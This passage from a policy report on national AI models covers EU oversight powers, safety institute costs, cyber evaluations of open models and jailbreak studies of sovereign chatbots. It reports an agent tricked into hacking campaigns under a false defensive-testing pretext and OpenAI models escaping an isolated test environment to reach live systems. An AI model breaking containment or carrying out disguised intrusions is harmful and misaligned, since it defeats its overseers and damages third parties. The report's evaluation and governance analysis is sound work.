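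Critics doubt that such arrangements amount to oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Similar ties might require an accountant to give up an audit. METR's reviews since the post appeared in September somewhat weaken the point about independence, because they include findings unfavourable to Anthropic. The point about authority still stands, because METR's access depends on the company's consent.

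### The EU's legal powers

The European Union has the authority that METR lacks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains the steps:

1. The Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents, summaries of the training data and other compliance records.
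2. If these aren't enough, or if its panel of scientists raises an alert about a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer must provide access, which can include source code.
3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 3 percent is more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the Act lists such refusals among the breaches subject to the 3 percent maximum. The rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out.

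No EU member needed a national model to get these powers. Estonia has them through the European Commission, which enforces the rules centrally, so Estonia doesn't need its own team to inspect ChatGPT. Switzerland built the most auditable national model in Europe but has no share in these powers because it is outside the EU. Estonia is therefore better placed than Switzerland to oversee closed foreign models.

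The European Commission's powers are new, and it says it will try technical dialogue with developers before using them. Staffing may be the main constraint. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small and qualified outside evaluators as scarce. Christoph also cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, who would cost $24 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be the first real test of the new powers.

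A small state outside the EU can pass a similar law but would struggle to enforce it. A developer facing a large fine in Uruguay, for example, could stop serving the country. Brazil or Indonesia could threaten a developer with the loss of a much bigger market.

Smaller states can also get information by writing audit rights into government contracts and by using whatever the EU makes public. Christoph notes that regulators in other countries could build on the EU's findings if these are useful and portable.

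States could also bargain. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarises a June 2026 workshop at which experts discussed a deal in which the United States would guarantee access to frontier AI in return for safety commitments. The idea seems most workable for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy. They could ask for testing rights as part of the deal.

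### Which institutes exist and what they cost

Few small or middle-income states have a public body that tests AI models. The ten governments that founded an international network of safety institutes in November 2024 included only one small state, Singapore, and only one middle-income country, Kenya, which didn't yet have an institute. India announced a safety institute in January 2025.

The table gives the figures governments announced around the time they set these bodies up, so some are out of date. "Comparator" again marks richer and larger countries, and a dash means there is no confirmed figure.

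| Country | Money | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom (comparator) | £100 million to start in 2023 | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 |
| United States (comparator) | About $10 million in 2024 | — |
| Canada (comparator) | C$50 million over five years | — |
| South Korea (comparator) | — | About 30 planned |
| Singapore (small, rich) | S$50 million for the university centre that houses the institute | — |
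| India (middle-income) | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Spread across universities and other partners |

Canada's budget comes to about $7 million a year in US dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and talent would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. This order-of-magnitude estimate also covers training people to operate and adapt AI systems, and it suits a country that wants something like the British institute. At $20 million a year, evaluation would cost about two-thirds as much as continuous training from scratch and more than ten times as much as the adaptation team of ten, although critics of national models sometimes treat it as the cheap alternative.

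A much smaller unit could still test the models that schools, courts and hospitals use, in the languages people speak there. It would cost about $2 million a year: $1.3 million for twelve people at $110,000 each, $300,000 for API access and rented chips, and $400,000 for outside specialists and test-writing. It couldn't judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and would have to rely on the British or American government or METR for that.

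The small unit would cost 0.7 percent of yearly public research spending in Uruguay and 0.8 percent in Ghana. A $20 million institute would cost 7 percent in Uruguay and 8 percent in Ghana, but less than 1 percent in Indonesia, Brazil or Switzerland.

Uruguay and Ghana would have trouble paying for both the small unit and the minimal national model costed earlier. Together these would cost $4.7 million a year, which is 1.6 percent of Uruguay's research spending and 1.9 percent of Ghana's, while the suggested limit is 1 percent.

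Money may not be the main reason so few institutes exist. The Stanford memo finds that large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks or rogue AI agents have not been central to debates about AI sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies. When Washington cut off Fable 5 in June, governments abroad mostly worried about the American power to switch models off, and much less about what the model could do. National models are largely a response to that worry, so they probably won't produce much oversight as a side effect.

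### When the builder is also the regulator

A small state has few AI specialists, so the obvious way to save money is to have those who adapt the national model also test other models. This creates a conflict of interest that already exists on a larger scale.

South Korea's science ministry runs both of the country's model programmes and is responsible for its AI law, in force since January 2026. Singapore's IMDA is a partner in the national language model programme and organises public tests of AI models. The IndiaAI Mission pays for models and for India's AI safety institute. The European Commission has a milder conflict between promoting and overseeing AI, since it subsidises European AI computing centres while supervising developers that include France's Mistral.

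Anthropic's announcement says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, a safety institute isn't independent when it tests a national model that its own ministry paid for.

This conflict of interest can distort oversight. A minister who launched the model has a reason to delay publishing a bad test result. Officials may choose tests that suit the national model, as when Chile's AI centre measured Latam-GPT's local knowledge with a test it had produced itself. They may also apply stricter standards to foreign competitors, which those developers would call protectionism.

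The most serious case is political content. Lu and colleagues consider it an advantage that a government with its own model can set its own rules for political neutrality. But the government then also decides what its chatbot says about the government, and a regulator that reports to the minister responsible for the model is badly placed to object. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI systems can become tools of digital authoritarianism.

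A state can reduce the conflict of interest without hiring many more people. The test unit can report to the national audit office or the data protection authority instead of the ministry that pays for the model, and the law can require it to publish its results on a fixed schedule. Two countries, such as Uruguay and Paraguay, can also test each other's systems. They would need to agree beforehand on access, confidentiality, and what happens if one side objects to the result.

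## Do national models spread dangerous capabilities?

National models add very little to the dangerous capabilities anyone can already get, because nearly all of them are weaker than open-weight models that are free to download. Since November 2026, these free models have included a Chinese one that attacks simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5, one of the two models that the US government closed to foreigners in June.

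National projects spread chatbots that people can easily trick into giving harmful answers in the local language, and they let governments control what a chatbot says and who reads its logs. They could add serious risk if companies stopped releasing strong open models and a well-funded state kept building its own models.

### What anyone can already download

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two hacking tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran on Kimi K3 in July. One of them, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for the stages it reaches, up to full code execution, which lets an attacker take over the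 target.

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The closed models' average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 (best open model in June) | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
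| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with full code execution | — | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | — | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

The gap is smaller for an ordinary user than the table suggests, because the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network was easy to attack, with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it that was built in deliberately. Kimi K3's one success shows that it can take over a small, badly defended network once somebody has given it a way in.

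Tests by the security company Irregular gave similar results. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 did clearly better than the older GLM-5.2 on a suite where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, but had no verified successes on a harder set. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

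Open models are also only months behind closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. The company said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data while keeping general coding skills, because it did not want to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). But UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it level with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model finished the hardest one. Moonshot has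 kept its stated aim because the best closed models have advanced since June, but anyone can still download a very capable hacking model. It is unclear how much ability the curbs removed, because there is no version trained on the full data to compare it with.

### How much a weaker national model adds

The extra risk from a national model is what somebody can do with it that they couldn't do with the best model already available. For hacking, that is close to nothing. About two-thirds of the from-scratch national models on CNAS's list have less than one-fortieth of Kimi K3's parameters. That ratio exaggerates the difference, since Kimi K3 activates only a small share of its parameters for each token, but the national models also score lower on tests.

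South Korea's A.X K1 is probably the strongest national model with detailed public scores. It roughly matched DeepSeek-V3.1 in mathematics but was far behind it with long documents, which matters because a long attack requires a model to keep track of a lot of text. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly better than DeepSeek-V3.1 at hacking, but the later Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are much stronger. An attacker who can choose among these models has no reason to pick the Korean one.

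Attackers can also use closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous hacking campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state got the company's coding agent to carry out attacks by falsely presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

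An adapted model inherits the abilities of its base, but the base model is usually available from the same download site. Training Llama further on Estonian or Khmer text does not make it more useful to a hacker.

A national model can still help a fraudster who needs fluent text in a language that other open models write badly. Closed models often handle such languages better, as in the Nigerian test described earlier, but their developers can ban a fraudster's account. Nobody can cut off a fraudster who has downloaded a model. This risk comes with the project's main benefit, because the fluency that helps a clinic write to patients in Hausa also helps someone impersonate the clinic.

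Heavy further training is a more serious exception. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, produced within about three months of K3. A state that wanted a strong hacking model would therefore do better to start from a strong open model than to train its own from scratch. An army or security agency might have a defensive reason to pay for a hacking model. The CNAS index includes a French defence AI programme and a Ukrainian defence data platform, though neither listing is evidence of work on hacking.

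Most of the public evidence concerns hacking, and UK AISI warns that its results don't apply to other abilities. A model trained on rare biological data that other developers lack could be more dangerous than its size suggests, so its developers should have specialists test it before release.

### Thin safety testing

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so safety tests on an open national model give a state little information about what determined attackers could do with it. The tests still matter for other users, including the schoolchildren and patients who will use the official chatbot.

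National models have done poorly in safety tests so far. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from six countries, some of them adapted for a national language. Each model was given ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime and self-harm, and each request was rewritten with 75 prompts known to trick models, for a total of 750 attempts per model. The attempts succeeded 15.6 percent of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and two to three times as often against its Thai version, Typhoon, and its Nordic version, from Sweden's national AI centre. Neither the Thai nor the Nordic project had documented any safety measures.

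Further training probably caused this. Meta tuned Llama to decline harmful requests, and new training on ordinary text can weaken that tuning even if nobody intends it. Adding back part of Meta's chat tuning, as the Estonian team did, may restore some of the refusals, and testing this would cost almost nothing. The study used only one method of attack on models that are now about two years old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models.

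A newer benchmark, *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers more countries. It tested 27 local models from nine countries, including A.X K1 and two versions of Indonesia's Sahabat-AI. The team, which includes two researchers from South Korea's AI safety institute, wrote 450 trick prompts per country. Many are based on local crimes that translated English tests would miss, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many Korean tenants pay.

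Some local models looked safe only because they could not process the question well enough to answer it. Of the seven that gave harmful help in fewer than 35 percent of cases, four gave irrelevant or incoherent replies more often than proper refusals. Across all 27 models, those that gave less harmful help tended to give more of these failed replies (a correlation of -0.81), partly because a reply can't count as both. A low rate of harmful answers may therefore reflect a model's poor language ability, so a ministry that publishes this rate should also publish the rate of irrelevant or incoherent replies.

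Local models also often missed violations of local customs. Choi and colleagues hid cultural mistakes in everyday requests. In one, a Turkish user planned to throw away bread, which is disrespectful in Türkiye. Most local models detected fewer than 15 percent of the mistakes, and several detected none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from Google, detected an average of 76.1 percent across ten countries.

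The base model matters a lot too. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful help in 2.8 percent of cases, while the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick did so in 92 percent and Mistral Large 3 in 98.8 percent. National teams can download only open-weight models, and many build on Llama or Mistral. But Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which is also open, gave harmful help in 18.1 percent of cases, far less often than those two.

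Testing a model's safety only in English isn't enough. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) put the same prompts to models in 12 South Asian languages, and the safety verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. Some models refused harmless requests in the less common scripts, and others gave harmful answers.

Small states can copy an existing method for testing models in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which Singapore's safety institute led its counterparts in testing two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. One aim was to check whether a model can grade other models' answers as reliably as people do. The paper recommends varying the grading model and the wording and language of its instructions, because the grades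 may change with each.

Limited testing is hard to justify on grounds of cost. If a native speaker takes five minutes to judge an answer, 450 answers take about a working week. Writing good prompts takes longer, but a country can start with the shared categories in *XL-SafetyBench*, which are free to use.

### Chips, people and stored weights

Computing clusters are spreading faster than models, but most are much too small to train a frontier model. At 30 percent utilisation, 1,560 H100s would take about 34 years to perform the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4, and Switzerland's entire Alps machine would take about five years.

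Running a dangerous model takes far less computing than training one, and an attacker doesn't need a national cluster to do it. UK AISI put the cost of one long attempt to attack a simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Apart from chip diversion, a national cluster adds most to the danger when its owner rents it out without checking who the customers are.

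Accidents may be a bigger worry than attackers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated. The models, running with reduced safeguards, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test, because the models had been instructed to look for ways through a computer system. A national team that runs hacking tests on a strong open model could make the same mistake with fewer security staff to notice. Moonshot warns that its own model, Kimi K3, may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. A state should therefore keep such tests off any machine connected to government networks.

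Trained staff also pose some risk, though mostly a small one. Cleaning Lao text or keeping 1,000 chips busy doesn't teach anyone to attack a power grid. Engineers who run large-scale reinforcement learning have more sensitive skills, since Moonshot credits that stage of training for K3.1 Pro's gains, but small adaptation teams do little of it.

The protection that stored weights need depends on the model. Nobody needs to steal an open model, but someone might tamper with a ministry's copy, so the ministry should regularly check its files against the published originals. A model tuned on tax or medical records is worth stealing because it may repeat parts of those records, and a 70-billion-parameter model fits on a small portable drive. A hacking model secretly trained by a security agency would need the strictest protection, which a small state might not be able to provide.

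### Censorship and surveillance by the state

A government that controls a chatbot can also misuse it. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but much less in English, Spanish and Arabic. A private company developed the model, but the result shows how political limits can apply to one group of users while outsiders testing in English see little of them.

A government can make a chatbot give approved answers without training its own model. It can tune an open model on a few thousand examples of those answers, or add instructions that users never see. The main effect of a national programme is to put the chatbot into schools and public offices and give its answers official weight. The harm is limited while people can still use ChatGPT, and much greater if the government blocks foreign services.

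Citizens can check for some of this by asking the chatbot 200 political questions in both the national language and English, then comparing the answers. If the state publishes the weights, a university can repeat the test on a fixed version, and people can see whether the public chatbot gives the same answers. For a weak model, this benefit easily outweighs the small risk of helping criminals.

A government that wants to monitor users needs their conversation logs, which it can analyze with any model. If a million people each ask ten 50-token questions a day, processing a year of questions would take about 180 billion tokens and cost less than $40,000 at the lowest API price assumed earlier. A state that hosts a foreign model unchanged gets the same logs, so refusing to build a national model does not protect privacy. Laws that require a court order to read conversations and set a deadline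 for deleting them would protect it much better, as long as a regulator independent of the ministry enforces them.

### Do more builders reduce dependence on two countries?

Supporters of national models argue that concentration is itself a danger. Two governments can decide who uses the strongest systems, and the US government showed in June how quickly it could cut off its allies. With more builders, any one government would have less power over everyone else.

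The argument is right about the danger, but today's national models do little to reduce it. If all 21 from-scratch models on CNAS's list had each used as much compute as the larger Apertus model, they would have used 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, about a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4. That total is an overestimate, because most of the models are smaller. Most of the developers also train on American chips.

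Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance describes two possible futures. In one, the leading companies pull away from open models, and the United States gains great influence over other economies. In the other, open models stay good enough for most purposes, and the race for the frontier matters less to everyone else. For now, Chinese companies and a few others do far more than national projects to keep open models competitive. Workshop participants also discussed a "third stack", a set of open models and varied hardware that middle powers would buy together. These countries would have to agree on shared standards, and Washington could undermine the plan by offering separate deals to individual members.

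Having more developers of strong models would also increase the risk of a dangerous release. Moonshot's promise not to push the hacking frontier with open weights works only if other developers of strong open models do the same. A careless release is more likely with twenty such developers than with five, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. National projects currently produce weak models, so they do little to reduce concentration or to increase this danger.

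### If national models came within a year of the frontier

The extra risk from a national model depends on how it compares with the best open model. A national model one year behind the frontier would trail open models that are four to seven months behind it. Releasing it would add little risk as long as companies kept publishing open models.

Developers may not keep releasing strong open models. China's draft export rules would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. Moonshot already leaves hacking data out of its training, and Meta has withheld its newest model. If strong open releases stopped altogether, the best downloadable model would stay at its last level while national models kept improving. A national model that stayed one year behind the frontier would overtake the best downloadable model within five to eight months,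 and one that stayed three years behind would take about two and a half years.

Many governments want to train from scratch because they fear that open releases will end. If those releases do end, a strong national model would become more useful to the state but also riskier to publish. The government could keep the weights private, run the model on its own servers, and let outsiders use it under supervision. This would make the model harder to audit than an open one like Apertus, so the government should give outside testers access to the weights.

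A state could decide now, while the choice is easy, to publish a model's weights only if the model scores no higher on tests of hacking and biological knowledge than the best model already available for download. Apertus and the adapted models would almost certainly pass. Ten attempts to hack a simulated network cost under $1,000 in tokens at UK AISI's prices, but the state would need help from an institute that already has the networks and specialists.

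South Korea is the country most likely to need such a rule before 2030. Its frontier programme starts in March 2027, and if it succeeds, the state and the companies will own a model that other countries and criminals would want. The state and the companies should agree on who decides what happens to the model's weights before the money is spent.
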